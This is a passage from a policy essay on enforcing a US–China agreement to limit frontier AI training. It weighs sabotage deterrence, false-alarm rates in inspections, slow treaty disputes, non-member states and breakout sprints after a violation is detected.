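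Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. Iran's nuclear programme survived Stuxnet, and a developer can copy its model, repair its software or move the work to another site. MAIM's supporters can answer that a rival could strike again, and that even a few months' delay would leave time to negotiate. Their argument is most convincing while frontier training needs huge, visible sites, because a saboteur may not know where to strike once 1,000 hidden chips are enough.

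The risk of escalation is harder to answer. A government whose data centre was bombed would be under great pressure to retaliate. Covert cyberattacks are less provocative, but the victim may mistake the damage for an ordinary fault, and an attack it doesn't recognise can't deter it. MAIM therefore works best as a last resort to back up an agreement. It gives states a reason to accept inspections, since inspectors can show a nervous rival that there is nothing to attack.

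### False accusations and slow disputes

When violations are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a country is cheating, and a check detects 80% of cheats but wrongly accuses 5% of honest countries. After an alarm, the chance that the country is cheating is only

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 25%

If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance of a violation is 84%. Bombing a data centre after the first alarm would usually hit an innocent country, while asking for an explanation would do little harm. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, starting with questions and focused investigations, then moving to more intrusive checks at one site, temporary pauses of a cluster and partial penalties.

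MIRI's draft is riskier in this respect, because it treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that miscounted its FLOP could put its country in the same category as a secret weapons project. Inspectors would also have to find out whether a government, a company or someone renting its chips committed the violation. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud providers and governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice. Failure to report one would suggest they were involved.

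Disputes can drag on even when the accuser has good evidence. The Obama administration first raised its concerns about Russia's banned cruise missile in 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia repeatedly denied any violation. The United States did not call a meeting of the treaty's dispute commission until October 2016, or publish the missile's Russian name until late 2017. Dozens of AI training runs could finish in the six years before the United States left the treaty. The Carnegie Endowment similarly doubted that the International Court of Justice could settle nuclear disputes quickly enough. An AI agreement would need a standing technical panel that could give an opinion within days, using rules of evidence that the parties had accepted before anyone was under suspicion.

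### States that stay outside

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind anyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if both countries stopped, the next closest country would reach today's frontier in perhaps a couple of years. They propose denying outsiders advanced chips and the machines to make them, while offering members security and access to AI for permitted uses. Baker and colleagues also suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative countries.

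This could work against most countries, because very few can make advanced chips. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows the limits of this approach. It has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left and built them too. The treaty is still useful, since a few additional nuclear states have not caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence would, so they want members to be free to attack projects in countries outside the agreement. Those countries would not have agreed to refrain from retaliating, and some of them have nuclear weapons.

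### When detection starts a sprint

A state that knows it has been caught may decide to finish its training run. Suppose it has used 10,000 hidden H100s for 200 days of a 289-day run. Those chips would need another 89 days, but if the state stops hiding and moves the run to a declared site with 100,000 H100s, it can finish in about nine. The accuser may start its own run in response. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders who fear a secret project might consider abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

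Breakout time depends on the declared chips as well as the hidden ones. A site with 100,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's cap on training compute in about seven hours, though training a dangerous model would probably take much longer. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using AI. They estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if countries dismantled their chips and chip factories. Without going that far, the parties could put large clusters under joint guard, or use chips that stop working unless their licences are regularly renewed.

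The timetable for disputes matters too. Under the MIRI draft, the accused state could spend five of its nine days preparing an explanation. An automatic freeze on large training runs in both countries, from a formal accusation until the inspectors report, would prevent a sprint at any site they controlled. But it would also let either government interrupt the other's AI industry by making an accusation, so the parties would have to limit the number of accusations, much as New START limited inspections.
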